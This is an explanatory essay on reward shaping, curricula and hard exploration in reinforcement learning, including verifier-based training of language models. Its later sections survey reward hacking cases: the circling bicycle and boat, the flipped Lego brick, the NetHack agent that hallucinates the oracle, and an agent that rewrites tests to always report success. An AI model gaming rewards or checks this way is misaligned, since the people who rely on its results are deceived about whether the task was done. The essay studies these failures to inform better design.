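# Reward Shaping and Curricula as Hints for Hard Exploration, and How Shaped Rewards Are Exploited

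## Why some tasks are hard to learn by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called a reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers have used the method to teach programs backgammon and Go, to control robots and, more recently, to make language models better at mathematics. The method depends on the agent earning some reward early on, if only by luck. On many tasks the agent earns none, because the reward comes only when the whole task is done and an untrained agent never finishes it.

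Designers usually respond by helping the agent. They may add extra rewards for apparent progress, which is called reward shaping, or set a series of easier tasks first, which is called a curriculum. This help has let agents learn some tasks they otherwise could not, but it has also led some agents to keep collecting the extra rewards without ever doing the task.

### States, actions, rewards and values

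At every step, the environment is in some *state*, such as the position of the pieces in a game or the text a language model has written so far. The agent chooses an *action*, the state changes, and the agent receives a reward, which may be zero or negative. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions. In modern systems, the policy is usually a trained neural network that gives each possible action a probability. The *task reward* is the reward meant to define success at the task, though a designer can easily write one that fails to capture what she wants.

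What the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, the total of the rewards from now until the end of the attempt. Later rewards usually count for less, and a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current action, r₁ is the reward for the next one, and so on. If γ is 0.99 and the agent's only reward is a reward of 1 for the twentieth action, the return from the start is 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.83.

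The *value* V of a state is the average return the agent would get by starting there and following its policy. The value Q of an action in a state is the average return if the agent takes that action first and then follows its policy. The action's *advantage* is the difference, Q − V. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes it as the benefit of taking that action once compared with following the policy throughout. The agent should learn to take actions with a positive advantage more often.

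The agent has to estimate these quantities from experience. It is not told which action would have been right, so it learns what an action is worth by taking it and seeing what follows. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen only behaviour that the agent has already tried. A neural network generalises, so a success in one state can raise the chance of good actions in similar states, but the agent has to succeed somewhere first.

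### A lock with twenty choices

For example, a lock might open after 20 correct presses in a row. At each step, one of two buttons is correct, and pressing the other resets the lock and ends the attempt. Opening the lock earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0.

An agent that presses at random opens this lock once in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) attempts on average, and after that many attempts there is still a 37% chance that it has never succeeded. Half of its attempts end at the first press, and only one in 1,024 gets past the tenth. An attempt that fails at the last press earns the same reward as one that fails at the first, so an agent that learns from reward alone cannot tell which failed attempts came closer to opening the lock.

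Under random play, the start of the lock has a value of less than one millionth. The right first button has a Q of twice that value, and the wrong one has a Q of zero. The agent has to discover this difference from its own attempts, and all of its estimates are zero until its first success. After 19 correct presses, by contrast, the right button has a Q of 1 and the wrong one has a Q of zero, so a few tries are enough to tell them apart. This is why a designer might teach the lock backwards, starting from the last press.

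A *sparse reward* is a task reward that is zero for almost everything an untrained agent does. *Fill in the Blanks* (2025) describes the typical case, in which the reward is nonzero only when the agent succeeds or fails. *Hard exploration* is a learning problem in which an untrained agent almost never reaches any reward by trying things at random. A sparse reward does not always make exploration hard, because the difficulty also depends on how long the task is and how easily the agent can recover from mistakes. For example, a lock with three presses gives a reward only at the end, but random presses open it one time in eight. *ReversedQ* (2026) lists what makes a lock task hard to explore: the reward is sparse and comes late, only one action makes progress at each step, and an error cannot be undone.

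The number of attempts an agent needs also depends on how it explores. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses a lock of this kind, a standard example in reinforcement learning theory, to show how inefficient blind exploration is. If the lock has H steps, a method that does not adapt its exploration to what it has seen must guess all H actions at once, and needs on the order of 2ᴴ attempts. Methods that do adapt can succeed in a number of attempts that grows only polynomially with the number of steps, states and actions. In the 20-step case, an agent that remembered which press reset the lock would learn one correct button from every failure and open the lock by its 21st attempt.

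That sort of bookkeeping is simple when there are 20 states and the agent can tell them apart, but much harder when the agent sees camera images or long texts, which hardly ever repeat exactly. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested its method on a harder version of the task, with 100 steps, ten actions and high-dimensional observations instead of a plain step number. Random play finds the best reward with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The task also contains a small reward that is easy to collect, but collecting it rules out the large one for the rest of the attempt, so an agent that learns from the first reward it finds learns the wrong behavior.

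The problem also affects agents that don't keep pressing buttons at random. *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019) tested PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on locks with noisy observations, where each action had a 10% chance of having its effect reversed. On the longer locks, PPO never collected any reward. With an added bonus for unfamiliar states, it eventually succeeded, but only after many attempts.

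### The same problem in language models

Hard exploration takes a slightly different form in language models. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setup, in which the model writes several complete attempts at a question, called *rollouts*, and a program called the verifier gives each one a 1 if its final answer is correct and a 0 if it is not. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) credits to Shao and colleagues in 2024, then compares each rollout's reward with the group's average. It does not need the separate network that PPO trains to estimate values. If two of eight rollouts are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct ones are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below (the common version also divides by the spread of the group's rewards). Training then makes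 the correct rollouts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. But if all eight fail, every reward equals the average of zero, and there is no learning signal.

The signal also vanishes when all eight attempts succeed, but this matters less than when all eight fail, since the model can already do the question. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the questions on which practically every group fails the "dead zone". There can be many of them. On one set of hard problems, a model trained with ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% within 16 tries. Training of this kind often includes a second force that holds the model close to an earlier version of itself. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that this is the only force left when a whole group fails, and that it can cause the model to drift or even lose ability on hard questions.

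A language model does not start from random play, because it has trained on a great deal of mathematics before this stage begins. A question that is hopeless for one model may be routine for a larger one, so whether exploration is hard depends on the learner and how far it has been trained. As with the lock, though, the reward gives no credit for partial progress. A proof that goes wrong in its last line scores zero, the same as a page of nonsense, and GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in a rollout, whether it belongs to a good step or a bad one.

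*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in verifiers, notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers it accepts by mistake. If a model never solves a question properly but the verifier occasionally accepts one of its wrong answers, that answer is the only behaviour training can strengthen.

### Where the remedies came from

People rewarded partial progress in animals before they did so in computer programs. *How to Teach Animals*, a 1951 article by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, explained to ordinary readers how to teach a dog to touch the handle of a low cupboard with its nose. A trainer who waited for the dog to do this unprompted might wait a very long time, so Skinner's trainer starts by rewarding any movement. Once the dog is moving about, the trainer gives it food only for turning towards the cupboard, then only for stepping closer, then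 only for moving its nose towards the handle. Skinner thought even a beginner could usually teach this in five minutes. The method became known as shaping, and psychologists call its steps successive approximations to the final behaviour.

In Skinner's procedure, the trainer keeps raising the standard. Once the dog has learned to face the cupboard, the trainer stops rewarding it for doing so. The trainer also goes back a step if the dog loses what it had learned. A program that gives a fixed bonus for facing the cupboard at every time step, forever, does neither. Skinner also knew that this process can happen without intention. In his example, a mother answers her child only when the child raises its voice, then gets used to the new level, and so trains the child, by the same small steps, to be as annoying as possible.

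The other remedy, starting with easier tasks, has an early and clear example in *Training and Tracking in Robotics*, a 1985 paper by Selfridge, Sutton and Barto. Their controller had to keep a pole hinged to a simulated cart upright by pushing the cart left or right without running off the track. The only feedback came at failure, when the pole fell or the cart hit the end of the track. This reward is sparse, but exploration is not hard in the way it is for the lock, because even an untrained controller reaches the signal in every attempt, and some attempts last longer than others. Selfridge and colleagues compared training directly on the final task with training on an easier system first, counting how many times the controller failed before it could balance the pole for 10,000 steps, about 3.3 minutes of simulated time.

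| Final task | Failures, trained directly | Failures on the easier system | Further failures after the change | Total in stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track of 2 m instead of 4.8 m | more than 250 | 64 | 18, over three shortenings | 82 |
| Pole two-thirds as long and heavy | 119 | 67 | 6 | 73 |
| Pole ten times as heavy | 86 | 68 | 20 | 88 |

Using stages greatly reduced the total training needed for the short track, but did not reduce it for the heavy pole. Stages help when the easy task takes much less training than the hard one and leaves little to learn after the switch. The heavy pole was only slightly harder to learn than the standard one, and the extra training needed to adapt to it cancelled the saving.

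The same paper shows, in a small way, how extra rewards can interfere with the main task. To see whether the controller could learn to avoid a region, Selfridge and colleagues added a penalty, a tenth of the one for failure, whenever the pole stood within one degree of vertical. The time spent there fell from 22% to 8%. A larger penalty reduced this further, but it also made running into the end of the track relatively more attractive, and the controller failed more often at balancing.

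A designer who wants an agent to open the 20-step lock can therefore change the reward, the tasks, or what the learner is shown. She can give a small reward for each correct press. She can start the agent on a shorter lock, or on one that is already nearly open. Or she can give the agent the first 15 presses and leave it to find the rest, which is similar to how researchers now give a language model part of a worked solution. To reward or reveal a correct press, the designer must already know which press is correct. Changing the task can require much less knowledge. Selfridge and colleagues remarked that it takes no detailed knowledge of how performance varies across the possible solutions. For example, a designer can shorten a track without knowing this.

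## What it means to treat a reward as a hint

In *Thoughts on reward engineering*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers an agent that has to write an email. The reward is sparse because nearly every string of characters is nonsense. Designers often respond by making the reward easier to satisfy, which leaves what Christiano calls a "trail of breadcrumbs" towards good behaviour. He thinks the breadcrumbs are important, but that changing the reward function is, at least conceptually, the wrong way to provide them.

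Christiano would keep the stated problem fixed and treat any extra reward as side information about how to solve it. Early in training, the agent mostly optimises this hint. The designer then anneals towards the actual reward, which means shifting the weight gradually from one to the other. The essay contains no formula, but a simple version would be:

training reward = (1 − w) × task reward + w × hint

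Here w starts near 1 and falls to 0, so by the end the hint doesn't affect what counts as success. A bad hint therefore doesn't permanently redefine the task, but it can still waste time or lead the agent to learn bad habits. Whether annealing removes those habits is an empirical question.

Christiano treats demonstrations as hints too. Someone who shows an agent a well-written email wants it to learn something about where high reward lies, not to reproduce that email. A bonus for a sensible opening line serves the same purpose. He hopes that learning algorithms will eventually learn on their own how to use both kinds of information.

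Christiano applies the same reasoning to rewards that are too complicated to compute quickly, for instance because a person has to judge each result. He would give the agent a simpler measure as a hint, not as a replacement, and have it learn from the real reward whenever that is available. One commenter on the essay doubted that a few evaluations of the real reward would contain enough information to determine it. If they don't, the agent learns most of what it knows about the goal from the hint, and in practice it pursues the hint instead.

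The essay barely explains why changing the problem is dangerous. One reason is that an agent that maximises a sum of rewards cannot tell which part of the sum the designer cared about. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly this can go in a three-state example. The agent waits in a common state until it gets a rare chance to enter an intermediate state, which gives a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move to the goal, which gives a large reward and sends it back to waiting.

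Suppose the chance comes once in 100 steps and the reward at the goal is 100. An agent that always moves on earns 99 in a round of about 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designer sets the reward at the intermediate state to 5 to encourage progress. Staying there earns 5 per step, while the full round earns about 1.03, so the best policy under the new reward is to stay there forever. Under the original reward, this policy loses 1 per step, the worst possible result.

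Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a small fixed share of a state's value into its reward has this effect, provided the goal's reward is large enough and the chance to reach it is rare enough. The proof covers only their example, but they expect similar trouble wherever rewarding states are hard to revisit and merely promising ones are easy to revisit.

### Intention, reward, hint and proxy

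The designer's *intention* is the outcome she wants, and the task reward may not capture it. DeepMind (2020) treats designing an algorithm that finds high reward as a separate engineering problem from designing a reward function that captures the intended outcome.

Some intentions cannot be expressed as a reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer who accepts any behaviour except choosing the second of two actions in both of two states. In this example, any reward that makes the three acceptable policies equally optimal also makes the forbidden one optimal. She can rule it out only by letting the acceptable policies earn different amounts. They also prove that for some other tasks, no reward based on the current step alone works.

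A hint is any help that is not meant to change the goal, so it may be a shaping reward (an extra term added to the task reward), but also a demonstration or an easier task. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in that the agent optimises in place of the goal. (Christiano uses the word more loosely, for auxiliary rewards in general.)

The same reward can fit more than one of these descriptions. In the 20-step lock, a designer might give a reward of 0.05 for each correct press. If she adds this to the reward for opening the lock, it is a shaping reward, and if she also fades it out during training, she is using it as a hint. If she rewards only correct presses and not opening the lock, it is a proxy.

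To classify a reward term, a designer can ask whether she would still want it if the agent were already competent. If she would, the term is part of the task reward. If not, it is at most a hint, and she needs some way to keep the agent from pursuing it at the expense of the task.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) makes a similar distinction with the rule "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". Fuel cost is an outcome that would matter even to the owner of a perfectly driven car. Staying near the centre of the lane is only a way of driving well, and a good driver leaves the centre to avoid a pedestrian. Giving up some fuel economy to avoid a crash is a good trade because both reward terms measure things the designer wants, but an agent that drives worse to stay centred gains nothing she wants.

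### Four hard cases

Suppose an agent writes a program and earns a tenth of the reward for each of ten tests the program passes. If the customer can use only a program that works completely, the partial credit is a hint, and the designer has no reason to want it once the agent can write such a program. If a program that handles nine cases out of ten is useful to the customer, some partial credit belongs in the task reward.

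The tests are also a proxy for a working program. *Reward Function Design*, an online guide, gives the example of an agent that replaces the tests with code that always reports success. Removing partial credit would not help, because the fault is in the task reward itself.

For a delivery robot, a small penalty at every step may simply reflect that lateness is bad, and the designer would want it to still apply once the robot is competent. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) used a standard test problem with this kind of penalty, in which a two-part arm must swing its tip above a line as quickly as possible. The task reward was −1 per step, and an extra reward for the height of the tip served as the hint.

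In other tasks the designer does not care about speed and adds the penalty only to make the agent explore. If the agent's value estimates all start near zero, the estimate for each action it tries without success drops slightly below those for untried actions, so it tries those next. The penalty is then a hint, even though its formula may be the same as when speed matters.

Christiano lists artificially high discount rates among his hints. Raising the discount rate means lowering γ, which adds no reward but shortens the agent's planning horizon by making later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.8, a reward of 1 for the twentieth action is worth only 0.014 at the start, so the agent would prefer an immediate reward of 0.02. The short horizon can make learning easier, but it would make a competent agent perform worse unless the designer really does prefer early rewards that strongly.

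Nearly all driving researchers discount future rewards to help their algorithms learn. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* evaluates their reward functions without discounting, because a trip has a definite end and a late crash is as bad as an early one. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox lists both discounting and shaping as sources of misalignment.

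A strong chess player gives up a queen when that wins the game, so no designer would want to reward a strong player for captures. Even a small capture reward can distort play. If a win earns 1 and each captured piece earns 0.1, capturing all 15 pieces other than the king earns 1.5. An agent that could give checkmate now would earn more by capturing the remaining pieces first. The capture reward may still be a useful hint for a beginner that cannot yet find a checkmate, if it fades out in time.

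### The case for giving the agent a different goal

Research on *optimal rewards* rejects the assumption in Christiano's proposal that the agent should end up optimising the task reward. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) starts with a particular learning agent, a range of environments it may face, and a measure of success called fitness. The optimal reward is the reward function that leads to the highest average fitness when this agent learns from it. Fitness depends on the agent's whole life, including its early mistakes. The definition does not require the reward to resemble the fitness measure.

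Singh and colleagues tested the idea on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gained fitness for each step it was not hungry. Water added no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one punished thirst, which is not part of the fitness measure. The size of the penalty also mattered, because some rewards made relief from thirst so attractive that the agent did not eat often enough.

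Someone who agrees with Christiano can accept this result and treat the thirst penalty as an ordinary hint. A competent agent would drink even without the penalty, because it would know that drinking lets it eat.

Sorg and colleagues describe a harder case, in which the agent is a bird looking for worms at the ends of three corridors. The bird can plan far ahead, but it sees a worm only when standing on it and keeps no record of where it has looked. When rewarded only for eating worms, it found 0.0000086 worms per step, far fewer than a bird moving at random (0.0060). With a large extra reward for actions it had not taken recently, it found 0.0745. A bird that could keep track of where it had looked found 0.1153.

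More training would not give the first bird a memory, so it would never become competent enough for the designer to safely withdraw the extra reward. If she withdrew it anyway, the bird would presumably go back to finding almost nothing. Asking what she would want for a competent agent doesn't help much when she cannot build one.

In another experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The extra reward helped at intermediate planning depths. It made no difference once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, which was enough to reach any worm. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, an agent without limits gains nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's.

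*Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes two uses of a reward, evaluation and guidance. The designer's objective evaluates the agent, and the reward she builds into the agent guides its behaviour. If her objective is one of the candidates for the guiding reward, the optimal candidate cannot, by definition, do worse than the objective. On this view, the designer has an objective to protect, but she never needs to train the agent on it.

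That guarantee applies to the true optimum, which designers rarely find. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) returned to the food-and-water task, testing 5,196 reward functions with 200-step episodes. A reward's performance with one discount factor (γ) was almost no help in predicting its performance with another. One reward function led to roughly 87,000 to 102,000 steps without hunger over all of training when γ was 0.8, but only 5,000 to 20,000 when γ was 0.99. The optimal reward view predicts this, since the best reward depends on the agent, but a designer may therefore have to search again whenever she changes a setting. In a smaller comparison of 107 reward functions, the plain task measure was the best reward for both PPO and A2C, another standard algorithm.

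Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people experienced in reinforcement learning to write a reward for this task. Although the available algorithms could learn from the plain task measure, 97% added shaping. In 53% of cases, the final reward favoured the wrong behaviour in at least some layouts of the grid.

### What each view asks of a designer

A designer who treats extra rewards as hints specifies the task reward separately, reports the agent's score on it alongside the shaped score, and plans from the start how to withdraw the help. For example, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves, because an agent that drives badly may learn from the full penalty never to move.

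Another option is to use the designer's knowledge only to direct exploration. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) does this with rough estimates of each state's value. Its algorithm gives the agent a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions, which is larger where the estimates are high and shrinks as the agent gains experience. The algorithm also uses the estimates to cap the agent's own value estimates, so that the agent can stop exploring unpromising regions. In a maze where the agent starts in the middle, good estimates can let it skip half the search. The agent still learns the best policy for the task reward, as long as the caps are not set below the states' true values.

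Under the optimal reward view, the designer instead tries many rewards, measures each by her own objective, and keeps the best one for as long as the agent's limits stay the same. This search uses computing power that could have gone into better planning. Bratman and colleagues accounted for this and still found the search worthwhile in several simple tasks and in the board game Othello. The designer must also be able to measure her objective many times, which Christiano's expensive human judgements do not allow.

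The designer has to keep her objective separate from the reward the agent learns from, but designers often don't. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* found reward shaping in 13 of 19 published driving projects. It examined eight of those closely and found no statement of which reward terms defined the goal and which were there to help the agent learn.

Whether an extra reward should be temporary or permanent depends mostly on why the agent needs help. A beginner at chess lacks experience, so its rewards for captures should end as it improves. A bird without a memory needs its extra reward permanently, unless the designer gives it a memory. She should then check whether the old reward still helps.

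## How agents have exploited shaped rewards

An agent is *reward hacking*, or *specification gaming*, when it gets high reward through behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome" (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020, in *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind). In the best-known cases involving rewards for progress, the learning algorithm worked correctly, but the designers had chosen the wrong thing to reward. The cases differ in why the exploit earned high reward, and therefore in what would have prevented it.

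### Bonuses that an agent can collect again and again

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Balancing alone gives the agent little to learn from. In the version of the task that Randløv later used in *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, the agent received a reward of −1 if the bicycle fell and 0 otherwise. To get the bicycle to the goal, Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for riding towards it. In their first experiments they did not penalise riding away, and the agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

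The agent received the bonus for moving closer to the goal during about half of each lap, and no penalty for moving away during the other half. Circling also suited the balancing task, because a bicycle is very stable when ridden in circles of a certain size. In Randløv's later experiments, the bicycle covered 2.8 km in 1,000 seconds. At that speed, a lap would take between about 45 and 110 seconds, and the agent could keep collecting the bonus for as long as it stayed upright.

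The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrate the problem with a few positions in a row. Each step earns −1, and reaching the goal at the end of the row earns 100. The designer then adds 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back still earns −1, so going forward and back earns a total of 1. After 100 round trips, the agent has earned as much as the goal would have given it, and it can keep going.

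Klassen's example has no discounting. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, going back and forth forever is worth about 51, so the agent does better to finish. With γ at 0.999, it is worth about 501, so the agent does better never to finish. The same bonus can therefore be harmless in one training run and keep the agent from finishing in another that differs only in γ.

A penalty of 3 for every step back would remove the net gain, because the rewards for a round trip would total −2, as they did before the designer added anything. This penalty follows a general rule that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, under which an agent gains no net shaping reward by going in a loop. Randløv and Alstrøm did eventually get their bicycle to the goal. More recently, *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning* (2024)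 used a curriculum to train agents to steer a bicycle model through slaloms, lane changes and full circles.

Ng and colleagues also describe a soccer-playing robot that David Andre and Astro Teller were training. Possession matters in soccer, so Andre and Teller rewarded the robot for touching the ball. It learned to stay next to the ball and touch it as often as possible. Passing or shooting would have earned it less of this reward because it would have had to wait for its next touch.

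This story is less well documented than the bicycle story. According to the online list *Examples of AI’s behaving badly*, it comes from a personal communication to Stuart Russell, one of the three authors. *Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999) describes a simulated soccer team but does not mention the story, which may come from a different experiment. Andre and Teller built their team by genetic programming, which breeds programs by recombining the more successful ones, and they also gave credit for partial progress, including getting near the ball and kicking it.

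But their scoring scheme made ball-chasing a poor strategy. They ranked the kinds of success and scaled the scores so that each kind counted for more than all the lesser ones combined. They capped each player's kicking score for the whole game and then divided it by 100, while a win was worth 20 points more than a draw. Once a team could score goals, it had almost nothing to gain from extra kicks. The team finished in the middle of the field at the 1998 RoboCup tournament, against opponents largely programmed by hand.

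The best-known repeatable bonus is in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Players earn points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course, though most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. OpenAI trained its agent on the game's score.

The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. It drove in a large circle there, timing its turns to hit each target just as the target reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than any boat could by completing the course normally.

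This has the same structure as Marklund and colleagues' three-state example, where the agent stays at a rewarding halfway point because moving on would stop the reward. Before adding a bonus for progress, a designer can check for this problem on paper by working out how much reward the agent would get for undoing its progress and making it again.

### Measurements that something else can satisfy

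A bonus can also go wrong when the designer measures progress by something that usually accompanies it. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. An agent rewarded only for stacked bricks made no progress when both bricks started on the table, so they also rewarded the stages on the way:

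| Stage | What the program checked | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The point between the fingertips is in a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The bricks are stacked | 1.00 |

They also tried versions in which the reward rose smoothly as the arm approached the first brick and as it carried that brick towards the second. The agents learned to stack only when the reward included all of these parts. With rewards for reaching, grasping and stacking but no smooth guidance, they learned to grasp but not to stack.

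Popov and colleagues gave the agent a grasping reward when a chosen point on the brick was 3 cm above the table, reasoning that the brick could be that high only if the arm was holding it. At one stage of the work, they had chosen the wrong point. The agent flipped the brick over, which raised that point, and collected the reward without grasping the brick.

The table that Popov and colleagues published lists a fixed bonus for any height of the brick's bottom face above 3 cm, so an agent that had flipped the brick gained nothing by raising it further. Retellings often get this slightly wrong. Krakovna and colleagues write that the agent "was rewarded for the height of the bottom face" of the brick, which suggests that a greater height earned more reward. That would have given the agent a reason to lift the upturned brick or stack it on the other one. Krakovna later corrected the description.

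The flip also earned much less than stacking, if the rewards at the time were close to the published ones. An agent that collected 0.25 at every step would earn at most 37.5 in an attempt, whereas agents that stacked reliably earned more than 100. The arm kept to the flip because nothing it was likely to try next would earn more. The boat, by contrast, had found a strategy that earned more than finishing the race. Better exploration might therefore have led the arm to stacking, but it would only have helped the boat find its lagoon sooner.

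Popov and colleagues mention two other failures. In one, the agent learned to hold the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In the other, it held the brick properly but did not stack it, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. If this gap lasted four steps, the agent would lose a total reward of 1 and then gain an extra 0.75 per step, recovering the loss within two steps. But it would have to experience the loss at least once to learn this.

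Human judgement can also be a flawed measurement. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that was trained on a grasping task using the judgements of human evaluators. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping on the screen.

### Rewards that cause trouble only together

Isaac Lab's *Exploring the RL problem*, a tutorial for robot simulation software, gives a small example of two sensible rewards combining badly. A wheeled robot must drive in a commanded direction. Its reward is its forward speed multiplied by a measure of how well it faces that direction, which is negative when it faces away. The tutorial multiplies the two so that the robot gets no reward for speed alone.

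When the command points behind the robot, however, reversing makes both numbers negative and their product positive, so the simulated robots learned to drive backwards. A reward for forward speed or for facing the right way would have discouraged this. According to the tutorial, reversing may be acceptable for this robot, so whether it counts as an exploit depends on what the designer wanted.

The most elaborate case comes from NetHack, a game in which the player explores a dungeon that is different every time. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) gave agents several tasks in the game. The hardest was to find a character called the oracle, who lives several levels down. The task reward was 50 for reaching the oracle and nothing for anything else. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations.

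Klissarov and colleagues took their shaping reward from a language model. NetHack displays short messages about events, such as "The door opens." The researchers showed Llama 2 pairs of these messages and asked which was preferable, then trained a smaller network to turn the answers into a reward. They also reduced the reward for a message each time it reappeared in the same attempt, which would have stopped the agent from circling for points as the boat did.

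With both rewards, the agent completed the oracle task in about 30% of its attempts. But Klissarov and colleagues found that it almost never went past the first level. It survived for thousands of steps until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then killed it and ate the corpse. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters from the game, so the agent then looked for a monster and stood near it without attacking until the monster looked like the oracle. The program that gives the task reward checks only whether the oracle's symbol is near the agent, so it recorded a success.

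One of the paper's lead authors later explained how the agent survived next to a hostile monster while waiting for one particular hallucination. Pressing Enter changed the hallucination without letting any game time pass, so the agent could press it repeatedly while the monster stood still. NetHack has hundreds of kinds of monsters, so the wait would probably have been fatal if each change had taken game time.

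Agents trained on only one of the two rewards did not do this. An agent trained only on the language model's reward played cautiously, fighting more monsters, gaining experience and living longer. An agent trained only on the task reward never found the trick, which would have earned it the full 50, presumably because it lacked the skill to survive until a yellow mold appeared. Klissarov and colleagues call the effect "misalignment by composition" and suspect that it could also occur in chatbots trained on several rewards at once.

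The result also depended on the wording of the instructions to Llama 2. When Klissarov and colleagues rephrased them, keeping almost the same meaning, the agent learned to go down through the dungeon and find the real oracle. The same rephrasing made no significant difference on a different task, maximising the game score. A designer probably could not have predicted from the two texts which one would lead to hallucination.

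Krakovna and colleagues warn that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss. In NetHack, the algorithm stayed the same, and a useful hint enabled the agent to find an exploit. A hint that makes an agent more capable also makes it better at finding faults in the task reward.

### Was the hint at fault, or the task reward?

It is doubtful that CoastRunners, the standard example of reward shaping gone wrong, involved shaping. Krakovna and colleagues write that the agent received a shaping reward for hitting the targets, and that this changed the best policy from racing to circling. But in OpenAI's own account, the researchers used the game's score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. They do not mention a separate reward for finishing that the points for targets were added to.

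In OpenAI's training, the points for hitting targets were the agent's only reward, so they were the task reward, and a poor proxy for winning the race. The DeepMind description still has some merit. The targets lie along the route, presumably to lead players around it, and someone who wanted to win races wouldn't care whether a competent driver hit them. The points therefore look like a hint when judged by what a designer would still want from a competent agent.

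Whether the targets in CoastRunners count as a shaping reward matters because the usual fixes for shaping rewards assume a sound task reward underneath. A designer who believes the targets were only a hint might fade out their reward during training, which would have left the agent with no reward. She might instead add a penalty for undoing progress, following the rule of Ng and colleagues. But that rule preserves whatever policy is best under the task reward, so if the task reward is the score, circling would still be the best policy.

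OpenAI first needed a reward for the race itself, such as one based on finishing time or position. If an untrained agent rarely finished, OpenAI could then add back the reward for hitting targets as a hint, counting each target only once.

The remedies OpenAI discusses all either improve the task reward or avoid the need for one. The agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish the race. People could rate its attempts, and a very small number of ratings might have stopped the circling. Or the agent could learn from many similar games that finishing is usually the goal. OpenAI warns that this last approach could also go wrong, because an agent trained on games with only a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road never matters much.

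Krakovna and colleagues accept that it does not matter whether an agent wins through a loophole when researchers are using the game to compare learning algorithms. OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark of this kind. The run succeeded as a test of how well an algorithm maximises a given score, and failed only as a test of racing.

The Lego case has the opposite problem. Krakovna and colleagues use it to show that final outcomes are hard to specify, and propose a fuller description of a stacked brick, with its top face above its bottom face and its bottom face lined up with the brick below. But Popov and colleagues already had a separate reward for stacked bricks, and the flip did not exploit it, so the error was in the hint. Popov and colleagues could correct the hint by measuring the height of a point that stays low when the brick turns over. Fading out the grasping reward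 would also have stopped the flipping, but an agent that had learned only to flip would then again have had only the stacking reward, which it never reached.

In NetHack, the fault was in the task reward, and the shaping reward only helped the agent find it. Fading out the shaping reward would not remove the incentive, because the agent would still receive a task reward of 50 for the hallucinated oracle. Klissarov and colleagues also tried a version of the task that counted success only if the agent was not hallucinating. With the same kind of hint, the agent still performed well, though it succeeded less often.

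### How common are such exploits?

Krakovna and colleagues call these behaviours common, and by 2020 they had collected about 60 examples. This is good evidence that exploits take many forms and that capable designers fail to foresee them. It does not show how often exploits happen, because the list includes only cases where something went wrong, and nobody has counted the training runs where nothing did. Many of the examples also have little to do with shaping. In one, a simulated robot exploited an error in the physics by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground.

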